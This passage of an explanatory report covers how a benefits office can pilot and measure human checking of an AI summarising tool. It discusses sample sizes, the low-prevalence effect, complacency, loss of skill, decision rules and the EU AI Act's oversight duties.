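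The office would need about 4,000 summaries, or 200 per caseworker, to get 80 natural errors at this rate. At eight minutes per summary, each caseworker would spend almost 27 hours reviewing, compared with 2 hours and 40 minutes in the pilot. Planting errors saves this time, but the higher error rate can affect how carefully people check.

The pilot can't measure how often the tool is wrong, because the office chose what share of the pilot cases would contain tool errors. The office has to get the tool's error rate from the silent trial.

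### When nobody misses an error

Some errors are so serious that the office hopes nobody will miss them. Suppose the summary omits a warning in the file that the claimant's former partner is violent and must not learn the claimant's new address. If every caseworker who sees this summary notices the omission, the observed miss rate is zero.

The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero as well, which is absurd. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximations can't be used when no events occur. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an exact limit instead. If the true miss rate is *π*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

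*π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation on the right is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to remind surgeons who report a series of operations without a death that a death could still happen.

| Independent trials without a miss | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 59 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
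| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the office's design, only four caseworkers see each wrong summary. Even if all four catch the missing warning, the true miss rate could be as high as 53%. If all 20 caseworkers saw the summary and caught the error, that limit would fall to 14%. The office would need 59 caseworkers to lower it to 5%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%. It would also need 59 for a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of users, because both figures come from the same equation.

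If each of the 20 caseworkers reviewed 15 such errors, the 300 reviews would not be independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between reviews by the same caseworker, they would provide about as much information as 79 independent ones, and the limit would be nearly 4%. The caseworkers would also know what to look for after the first few missing warnings.

Carter and Woolson suggest that pilots can accept a lower confidence level than large trials because further testing normally follows. In their example, a cancer drug is expected to cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and researchers want to test an additional treatment that might prevent it. If none of seven patients given the treatment loses hearing, they can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. This reasoning suits a simulation pilot that leads to a limited live pilot with extra checks, but it is harder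 to defend if the office plans to deploy the tool straight afterwards.

The rule of three also applies to how often the tool makes a serious error. If the silent trial produced 1,000 summaries and none left out such a warning, the tool could still leave one out in up to 0.3% of all summaries, or 30 in 10,000. If the office multiplied this limit by the 14% miss rate and planned for about four undetected cases in 10,000, it would be treating two pessimistic limits as best estimates. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, caution that using upper limits in further calculations to be conservative may backfire. They prefer to combine the data with what is already known and to keep the full range of uncertainty. For the office, existing knowledge could include how often caseworkers overlook such warnings when they work without the tool.

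### More users or more cases?

Because of clustering, adding users and adding cases don't have the same effect. The table assumes a detection rate of 60% and a within-person correlation of 0.2, and leaves aside the clustering by error:

| Caseworkers | Planted errors each | Total | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 50 | 46% to 74% |
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 67 | 48% to 72% |
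| 40 | 4 | 160 | 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 83 | 49% to 71% |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 49% to 71% |

Doubling the number of caseworkers doubles the effective sample, while doubling the number of errors each one reviews increases it by only a third. With 20 caseworkers, the effective sample can't exceed 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100, however many errors each one reviews. Adding users therefore helps most when they differ widely in how they check.

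Adding cases helps most when participants perform similarly but some errors are harder to detect than others, provided the new cases contain new errors. If the intended users are a team of six specialists who are all already in the pilot, adding cases is the only way to expand it. It is also often cheaper than adding participants, who each have to be recruited, briefed and debriefed.

The office can calculate the pilot's size from the precision it needs. For a margin of 10 percentage points around a rate of 60%, it needs an effective sample size of 0.24 × (1.96 ÷ 0.10)², or about 92. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.6 gives 148 reviews of wrong summaries, or four each for 37 caseworkers. A margin of 5 points would take four times as many reviews.

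### Splitting the results

The office will also want to know whether new caseworkers miss more errors than experienced ones, and which errors are hardest to catch. Every split leaves fewer observations in each part. Suppose the 48 detected errors break down like this:

| Group | Errors caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a year's experience (5 people) | 8 of 20 | 40% | 18% to 66% |
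| More experience (15 people) | 40 of 60 | 67% | 51% to 80% |
| Omissions | 18 of 40 | 45% | 30% to 62% |
| Inventions | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| Wrong figures | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |

Experienced caseworkers appear to do better than new ones by 27 percentage points, but the interval for that difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the new caseworkers to 58 in favour of the experienced ones. There were only five new caseworkers, so the result might have been quite different if one of them had been absent.

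Splitting the results by both experience and error type leaves very few cases in each group. The five new caseworkers each saw one invention. If all five caught it, their true miss rate for inventions could still be as high as 45%. Drug safety researchers also apply the rule of three within subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and the limit rises as the subgroup gets smaller.

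The more ways the office splits its results, the more likely it is to find a difference that is due to chance. If it makes ten independent comparisons and no real differences exist, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The office should choose the one or two comparisons that matter before the pilot and recruit enough people for them. Estimating the new caseworkers' detection rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 37 of them with four planted errors each, which is more new caseworkers than many offices employ. A smaller office can still use the debriefings to find out why its new staff missed particular errors, which takes far fewer people than measuring how often they miss errors.

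## Why may users behave differently in daily work than in the pilot?

Recruiting more caseworkers narrows the margin of error around the detection rate, but it doesn't correct for a test that makes people more careful than they will be at work. In the benefits office's pilot, one summary in five was wrong. The caseworkers knew that some summaries contained deliberate errors, had eight uninterrupted minutes for each file and had never used the tool before. Their work will be very different a year after deployment, and most of the differences will probably lower the detection rate, though a few could raise it.

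### When errors become rare

People often miss things they rarely encounter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for an object in cluttered pictures and varied how many of the pictures contained one. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to Kunar (2022) in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

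Kunar describes two explanations for this low-prevalence effect. People stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and they want more evidence before they report a target. Some misses happen because people press the usual "absent" key out of habit, but the effect remains when researchers remove those misses.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained airport security staff also missed more targets when targets were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare.

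The most relevant evidence for a pilot comes from a hospital study that compared a test with ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added the cases so slowly that only about 1% of the images the radiologists read contained a cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in one laboratory session of about three hours.

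| | Share of images with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy images wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

Judging by the signal detection formulas, more than the radiologists' threshold changed. The criterion *c* rose from about −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists were less willing to report a cancer at work. But *d′* also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. A shift in threshold alone, if large enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20%, would have raised the miss rate only to about 17%. Other differences between the clinic and the laboratory, or chance, must account for the rest of the increase in misses.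 Evans and colleagues accept that their two settings differed in more than prevalence. They couldn't avoid this, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare, but no consistent change in sensitivity. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. In the benefits office, a reminder of the consequences of missing an error might help caseworkers who demand too much evidence before flagging one, but it may do little for those whose minds wander.

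Suppose the silent trial put the tool's error prevalence, the share of its outputs that are wrong, at 2%. Out of 10,000 summaries, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are right. The table compares what happens if the caseworkers keep their pilot rates with three ways in which their detection rate could fall to 40%:

| Behaviour in daily work | Wrong summaries accepted | Right summaries rejected | All rejections |
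|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the pilot (60% and 5%) | 80 | 490 | 610 |
| Only the detection rate falls (40% and 5%) | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| Caseworkers accept a third of summaries unread (40% and 3.3%) | 120 | About 330 | About 410 |
| Caseworkers want more evidence before they object (40% and 1.6%) | 120 | About 150 | About 230 |

In the last row, the constant *d′* of 1.90 and the fall to 40% are both assumptions. The fall of 20 percentage points, however, is close to the 18-point fall in Evans and colleagues' study.

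After deployment, the office sees only the last column. Rejections fall in every case, and a manager could easily conclude that the tool has improved. In the second row they fall by only 40, which nobody would notice in a year of claims.

A higher threshold can be sensible. If 98% of summaries are right, the caseworkers' pilot threshold minimises total harm only if a missed error is about 13 times as bad as a needless rejection. If it is only four times as bad, caseworkers using the best threshold would catch about 36% of errors. Evans and colleagues describe caution about reporting rare events as usually wise, but not in tasks such as cancer screening. In a benefits office, a missed error could well be more than 13 times as bad, but a caseworker can't be expected to work that out alone.

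The size of the effect in a benefits office is hard to predict. Comparing a figure with a payslip is a different task from searching a picture, and a caseworker who checks every fact in a fixed order has less reason to stop early. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where participants learned after every case whether they were right. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting items one at a time became more willing to put things in the rare category. Caseworkers seldom learn whether they were right, so their threshold may shift less than in the laboratory. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

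But rarity may do more harm when people have a tool to rely on. In earlier experiments that Kunar reviews, a computer marked likely targets, and a wrong mark reduced people's accuracy more when targets were rare than when they were common.

How often each type of error occurs also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening study in which people looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the tool often gets the rent wrong and almost never leaves out a warning about a violent former partner, caseworkers may become good at checking the rent and stop checking whether the warning is missing.

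### Observation, volunteers and novelty

People tend to concentrate when they know they are being tested. The laboratory readers in Evans and colleagues' study knew they were in an experiment. The radiologists in the clinic had also agreed to take part, but the hospital told them an image was a test case only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. None of them reported recognising a test case before then. The benefits office can't hide the test in a simulation pilot, because its caseworkers come to a session to review prepared files. The detection rate in the pilot is therefore probably higher than it would be in daily work.

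Observation can also have the opposite effect. If the office counts each person's corrections in daily work but not in the pilot, caseworkers may then correct less, like the staff in the Polish employment offices. The office should decide before the pilot what it will record about individual staff in daily work, and tell participants that the same rules will apply in the pilot.

Even if the office invites people at random, the pilot users are still volunteers, because people can decline. Suppose the office invited 28 caseworkers and 20 accepted. If those 20 catch 60% of the errors and the other 8 would have caught 40%, the rate will be about 54% when the tool becomes part of everyone's job and all 28 use it.

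The direction in which volunteers bias the result is harder to predict. People who agree to a test may be more conscientious than their colleagues, which would make the detection rate too high. But they may also like the tool more and check its output less. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital about using generative AI to write clinical documents. Those who used it at least weekly trusted its accuracy more than others did. Among these regular users, those with more trust tended to report checking a smaller share of the outputs (*ρ* = −0.31). If the benefits office had filled its pilot with enthusiasts, it might have underestimated how many errors its sceptics would catch and how many correct summaries they would reject.

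Users are curious about what a new tool can do, so they compare its first outputs with the file more closely than they will compare the five-hundredth. They are also still learning the screen, and some of their false rejections, and much of the time they take, may disappear with practice. The detection rate, the false rejection rate and the time users take can therefore all be higher in the pilot than in daily work.

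The office can look for signs of this in its own data. The files appear in random order, so about half of the planted errors fall in the first ten summaries each caseworker reviews. If caseworkers caught 27 of the 40 errors in the first half and 21 of the 40 in the second, their detection rate fell from 68% to 53% in under three hours. With so few errors, the drop could be due to chance or tiredness rather than fading interest. A limited two-month live pilot gives better evidence, because the office can compare the second week with the eighth at the same time of day.

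### A full caseload and growing complacency

In the pilot, reviewing summaries is the caseworkers' only task. In daily work they also answer the phone, chase missing documents and deal with claimants at the counter. Checking summaries is the easiest task to postpone, since no one complains when it isn't done.

Complacency means checking an automated system less because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied it with a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

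After about 20 minutes, participants using a system of constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant. A pilot in a quiet room resembles the monitoring-only condition, so it can make caseworkers seem good at catching errors when they are good at it only without other work.

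The experiment also suggests that users may become more complacent with a tool that performs steadily than with an erratic one. Most organisations want a steady tool, so they can't solve the problem by making it less predictable. The participants monitored gauges for two hours at most, so the results are weak evidence of how long caseworkers take to relax, or whether they ever stop relaxing.

Users may become complacent when they rarely notice errors. If 20% of summaries are wrong and a caseworker detects 60% of the errors, they notice one about every eight summaries. If only 2% are wrong and the detection rate stays the same, they notice one about every 83, which is about every eight working days for someone who handles ten claims a day. In the coding-agent experiment, the extra attention that followed a visible failure seemed to fade after a single correct task. Dissanayake and colleagues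 report that participants' confidence didn't become more accurate after they learned which of their earlier solutions were wrong, so a caseworker who remembers an old mistake may still feel sure about today's summaries.

Users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). A working day with 200 approvals might cause this fatigue even if a pilot with 20 did not.

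### What clinicians say about their own checking

Stoiacovici and colleagues provide one of the few estimates of how much people check AI outputs in ordinary work. From January to March 2026, they surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists, 56 of whom used generative AI for documents at least once a week. Most of these 56 used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, the 56 users said they verified 70.3% of the outputs line by line before entering them into the record. Of them, 64.3% had come across an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety.

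The remaining 30% of outputs may or may not be a problem. Suppose three doctors each check 70 of 100 drafts, and 10 of the drafts contain a serious error:

| How the doctor chooses | Errors among the 70 checked drafts | Errors among the 30 unchecked drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the drafts most likely to be wrong | 9 | 1 |
| Checks at random | 7 | 3 |
| Checks the short, easy drafts | 4 | 6 |

All three doctors could truthfully answer "70%". A doctor who checks the riskiest drafts is using limited time well, but one who checks the easy drafts lets more than half of the errors through unread. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't be used to determine whether doctors choose which drafts to check according to risk or have become complacent. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of the unchecked drafts with the patients' records.

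The answers are also estimates from memory, and staff may be reluctant to admit that they skip checks. The analysis included only 40% of the invited staff, all from one hospital and its affiliated university. The 70% is therefore useful mainly as evidence that regular users don't claim to check everything. An organisation that assumes complete checking in its risk assessment is assuming more checking than these clinicians report.

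Encountering errors may make users more careful rather than complacent. In one survey, users who had come across a serious error reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who hadn't. But careful users may simply have found more errors, and a survey taken at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right.

### Loss of skill

A caseworker needs to know how to read a file to notice when a summary gets it wrong. If the tool does most of the reading, that skill may fade. The pilot can't show this, because its participants learned to process claims without the tool.

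Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss among doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths, and in 22.4% in the three months after. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

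The doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients, which is a large effect if AI caused it. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before it, or the season or some other change at the centres may have affected the result. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, though they could adjust only for those they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. The doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a mark on the screen, in which case a few weeks without the AI might restore their performance.

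People can also detect less with an AI than without it even if they have lost no skill. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their skill was about the same in both conditions, so the lower rate reflects how they used the AI's output. An organisation that wants to detect a loss of skill has to test people without the tool, both before they start using it and again later.

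Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this problem worse. Their position paper from August 2026 builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents in three steps:

1. An agent carries out many steps faster than its user can follow, so the user approves work without having taken part in it.
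2. The user gathers less evidence, weighs fewer alternatives and loses track of the details. Over time, the skills needed to judge the work weaken, and beginners may never acquire them.
3. The agent still depends on that user to catch its mistakes, so oversight gets worse as people use the agent more.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Practice matters for many skills, but people can also learn by reviewing. A junior caseworker who reads hundreds of good summaries might learn faster what matters in a file. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on older research on automation and describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. They make a good case that organisations should test for loss of skill, but they don't establish how fast it happens or whether it affects every job.

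Their proposals include rotating reviewers to protect their attention, teaching them to recognise fatigue and preserving the skills of the job. For the benefits office, this could mean having each caseworker handle a few claims a month from the file alone. New caseworkers need this practice most, because within a few years the office may employ many people who have never processed a claim without a summary. The office can't use a pilot with today's caseworkers to predict how well those people will check the summaries.

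### Real stakes and what laboratory tasks leave out

No claimant can lose a payment in a simulation pilot, so caseworkers may check less carefully than they would in a real case. The pilot's detection rate would then be lower than the rate in daily work. Some experiments support this idea. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit from motivation, which reduced but did not eliminate people's tendency to miss rare targets.

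In the mammography study, radiologists missed more cancers when they believed patients were waiting for a result than when they knew nothing depended on their answer, so real stakes didn't make up for the other differences.

Real consequences also make it harder to object to the tool's output. In the pilot, a caseworker can reject a summary by clicking a button, with no further consequences. At work, rejecting it may delay a payment by a day, lengthen the queue and require an explanation to a supervisor. Higher stakes can therefore make people check more carefully for errors but less willing to act on the ones they find.

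The best evidence that people can do better at work than experiments suggest comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined a period when a technical fault caused errors in some of the scores. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

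The screeners may have succeeded because they had information the score didn't reflect. A screener hears or reads the allegation and can look up the family's history. Many experiments remove such information so that every participant sees the same case. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that clinicians, too, keep the final decision largely because they have experience and knowledge that the AI can't access. An experiment that gives participants only the AI's inputs removes their main way of correcting the AI.

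The comparison has limits. The researchers observed real decisions and did not plant errors, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. A screener can also disagree with a wrong score and make the right decision without suspecting a fault in the software. Outside knowledge is also more useful for judging a risk score than for checking a summary. To catch a wrong rent in a summary, a caseworker usually needs the tenancy agreement, which was also available in the pilot.

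All 20 files in the office's pilot belonged to claimants the caseworkers did not know. In daily work, a caseworker who has dealt with a claimant for two years may remember that she cleans offices in the evening, and would immediately notice if a summary listed only one employer. The pilot's detection rate may therefore be too low for long-standing claimants and about right for new ones. A limited live pilot could show the difference if the office records whether the caseworker already knew the claimant.

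### When the model changes

A supplier may update a tool several times a year, and after each update the pilot's results apply to a version the office no longer uses. The new version may make fewer errors, make different ones, or write in a more convincing style.

A model that makes fewer errors is better, but by less than it appears, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, connects this low-prevalence effect to model improvement and adds that the cost of checking can rise as models improve. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant requires more pay as the AI becomes more accurate.

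This effect would have to be large to cancel out the benefit of a more accurate model. Suppose an update cuts the tool's error prevalence from 2% to 1%, so that 100 of 10,000 summaries are wrong instead of 200. If caseworkers still catch 60% of the errors, they miss 40 instead of 80. They would miss 80 again only if their detection rate fell to 20%. The better model is therefore probably still an improvement for claimants, though the office may gain less than it would expect from the accuracy figures alone.

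Even if a tool lowers the error rate, total errors can rise if the volume of work grows. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps people submit three times as many, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5. The number of benefit claims depends mainly on how many people need help, so a summarising tool is unlikely to triple it. But the office might use the time it saves to give each caseworker more claims, which would leave less time for each check.

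A change in the type of error could matter more than a change in the rate. The office learned from the pilot that its tool tends to leave things out, and caseworkers have learned to look for a second employer that the tool missed. If the new version rarely omits anything but sometimes attributes one person's income to another, caseworkers will check for the wrong things out of habit. The overall error rate could stay the same, so someone who looked only at that rate would see no reason to repeat the pilot.

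### What a longer pilot can fix

Some of these differences come from how the office set up its pilot, and the office can reduce them. Others develop over months or years, or arise only after the pilot ends.

| Cause | What a longer or more realistic pilot can do | What only monitoring after deployment can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rare errors | Compare groups that see different shares of wrong summaries | Detection at the tool's real error rate, including its rarest errors |
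| Observation | Use the same logging and rules as in daily work | Behaviour when nobody is thinking about a test |
| Volunteers | Draw names at random and record who declines | How those who declined use the tool |
| Novelty | Run for several weeks and analyse the first ones separately | Little, if the pilot is long enough |
| Workload | Add phone calls, interruptions and a normal queue | Busy seasons, staff shortages and higher targets |
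| Complacency | Show whether checking declines within weeks | Whether it declines further over months or years |
| Loss of skill | Measure how well staff work without the tool | Whether that performance falls, and how new staff develop |
| Real stakes | Use real claims with a second check | Behaviour once the second check has gone |
| Model updates | Record the version and keep it fixed | The effect of every later version |

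Rare errors are the hardest of these problems to fix within a pilot, because a pilot with a realistic share of wrong summaries has too few errors to measure the detection rate precisely. The office could instead give half of the caseworkers two wrong summaries in 20 and the other half six in 20. This comparison would be too small to measure the effect precisely, but a detection rate of 75% in the group with six errors and 35% in the group with two would be a clear warning that caseworkers miss more errors when errors are rare.

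Before deploying the tool, the office should also measure how well its caseworkers perform without it, testing more people than the four colleagues who screened the errors. Once every caseworker works from summaries, the office can no longer collect this baseline to compare with their later performance.

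## What should a pilot's result decide, and what do rules require?

Measuring how caseworkers perform without the tool also tells the benefits office how well they need to check its summaries. Suppose that caseworkers without the tool make a severe error, one that changes a payment, in 0.5% of claims. Suppose also that the silent trial found such errors in 1% of summaries. The caseworkers then have to catch at least half of the tool's severe errors, or claimants will be worse off than before:

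minimum detection rate = 1 − (severe error rate without the tool ÷ severe error rate of the tool) = 1 − 0.5/1 = 50%

This assumes that caseworkers correct every error they catch and add none of their own. At exactly 50%, the office would make as many wrong payments as it does now and would only save time. If it wants fewer wrong payments, it has to set a higher minimum.

The maximum false rejection rate depends on how much of the saved time the office is willing to lose. Suppose the tool saves four minutes per claim and a needless rejection wastes ten. A false rejection rate of 15% then loses about a minute and a half per claim. If the office decides it won't accept a greater loss, it sets the maximum at 15%.

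### A decision rule fixed before the pilot

Along with the two limits, the office writes down what it will do in each case. It applies the limits to the 95% confidence intervals, not just to the observed rates:

| Pilot result | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole detection interval is above 50% and the whole false rejection interval is below 15% | Deploy, starting with a limited live pilot |
| At least one interval includes its limit, and neither is wholly on the wrong side | Fix the causes found in the debriefings and retest once |
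| Some kinds of claim pass and others don't, and the office named these kinds in advance | Narrow the use to the kinds that pass |
| Either interval is wholly on the wrong side for every kind of claim, or the retest doesn't pass | Abandon this version of the tool |

The caseworkers caught 48 of the 80 planted errors, or 60%. This is above the 50% minimum, but the interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the true rate could be below the minimum. The evidence is weaker for severe errors alone. If the caseworkers caught 24 of the 40 errors that would change a payment, the rate is still 60%, but the interval widens to about 43% to 77%. The false rejection rate passes because its entire interval, about 2% to 12%, is below 15%. Under the rule, the office has to make changes and retest.

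This may seem harsh on a team that scored above the minimum. The table shows how often a pilot of this size would pass a team under each rule, counting all 80 errors and assuming the same clustering within caseworkers as before:

| True detection rate | Passes if the observed rate is at least 50% | Passes if the whole interval is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 50% | About half | 3% |
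| 60% | 93% | About 30% |
| 70% | Over 99% | About 84% |

The stricter rule rarely passes a poor team, but it also fails most teams whose true rate is 60%. To pass such a team four times out of five, the office would need about 75 caseworkers with four planted errors each, which is more caseworkers than many offices employ. A small office that plans a limited live pilot next could use an 80% interval, which runs from about 51% to 69%, and the same result on the 48 planted errors would pass. Because the confidence level can decide the result, the office has to choose it before anyone sees the data.

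The rule also limits the number of retests. A team with a true rate of 50% has a 3% chance of passing the strict test by luck, but five attempts would raise that chance to about 14%.

Narrowing the use works only if the office can recognise the suitable cases beforehand. The caseworkers caught 75% of inventions and wrong figures but only 45% of omissions. The office can't restrict the tool to summaries without omissions, because it doesn't know which summaries those are. But it could have the tool extract the rent and income, and have caseworkers fill in the employers and household members from the file. It would then test this narrower version with new files, since the caseworkers' task would have changed.

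For a few errors, no realistic detection rate is good enough. If a summary omits the warning about a violent former partner, overlooking the omission even once could be disastrous, and a pilot with 20 caseworkers can't show that they would catch nearly every such omission. The office should copy that warning directly from the record to the screen, so that nobody depends on the summary for it.

Someone has to be willing to apply the rule when the result is disappointing, like the Amsterdam official who stopped Smart Check even though the project team wanted more time. In the benefits office, the person who decides should not be the person who bought the tool.

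### Should governments have to prove that oversight works?

So far the office has set its own standard. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that agencies should have to produce such evidence. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

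Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to support any human oversight it proposes with evidence that people can perform it. The public would review this justification before the agency could adopt the tool. The evidence could come first from laboratory experiments on laypeople and then from tests on the practitioners who will use the tool, with monitoring after adoption. When Green wrote, no policy that he knew of required such tests.

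An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, called for something similar. Its author and colleagues had run an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article recommended that the Act acknowledge that human oversight can't always work, and that it require randomised trials of oversight as part of the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It also said that if people can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy it in its current form.

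One objection to pilots is the staff time they take. The benefits office's sessions take 20 caseworkers 2 hours and 40 minutes each, or about 53 hours in total, plus the time to prepare the files and debrief the participants. An organisation that plans to use the tool for years can spare that time, but it might not be able to spare enough for a larger trial of every small tool.

Delaying deployment can lose more staff time than the pilot sessions take. In an office with 28 caseworkers who each handle ten claims a day, a tool that saves four minutes per claim saves almost 19 hours a day, so a three-day delay would lose more time than the sessions take.

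The office can't know whether a three-month delay would harm claimants until it has measured how often caseworkers detect severe errors. Over three months, the 28 caseworkers would process about 16,800 claims. Without the tool, they would make about 84 severe errors. With it, they would face 168 severe errors and miss about 67 if they detected 60% of them, or about 101 if they detected 40%. A delay would therefore cause 17 extra wrong payments at the 60% detection rate and prevent 17 at the 40% rate.

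These figures also address a fairness objection to Green's proposal. If only the new method has to be tested, the existing one can stay in use even if it is worse. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own. A requirement to test oversight should therefore include a comparison with current practice.

Another problem with placing the trial in the conformity assessment is that the provider carries out or arranges that assessment before the system goes on sale. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance. It would have an interest in passing and might test users who have plenty of time. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the organisation using a system controls many of the conditions that make oversight effective, such as training, review time and how it measures productivity. A provider's trial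 could therefore show that oversight is possible with its tool, but not that caseworkers would manage it in eight minutes per file.

The most serious objection to pilots is that they can give false assurance. An organisation that has passed a test may stop looking for problems, and may cite the result when someone challenges the tool. Green recognises that even effective oversight could lend legitimacy to a tool that an agency shouldn't use. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly warns in its consultation draft that attention to the details of human intervention can hide the larger issue that the decision itself is unethical. If a benefit rule is unjust, caseworkers who catch every error in the summaries will only apply it more accurately. A good pilot result is therefore never sufficient reason to deploy a tool, though a poor one can be a reason not to.

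### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require trials of oversight. An organisation's duties under the Act depend on its role. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A benefits office that buys a finished tool is a deployer, but one that has a tool developed and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider.

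The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A summarising tool is a borderline case because the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment, but not those that profile people. The office would need legal advice on whether the exemption applies, particularly if caseworkers usually rely on the summary.

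| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 27 | Certain deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights, including a description of how human oversight will work |
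| 60 | Provider that tests in real-world conditions | Follow a testing plan, with time limits and safeguards |

None of these articles explicitly requires measuring how many errors users catch. Article 14 comes closest, but it sets no detection rate. According to DLA Piper, the system has to enable overseers to understand its limitations, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and override or interrupt it. A provider could argue that clear instructions, confidence scores and a stop button meet this requirement, while a critic could reply that only testing overseers can show whether they oversee a system "effectively". Courts and technical standards may eventually settle the point.

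Such a measure could also fit under Article 9, since it already requires thresholds fixed in advance. But a provider could comply by measuring only the model.

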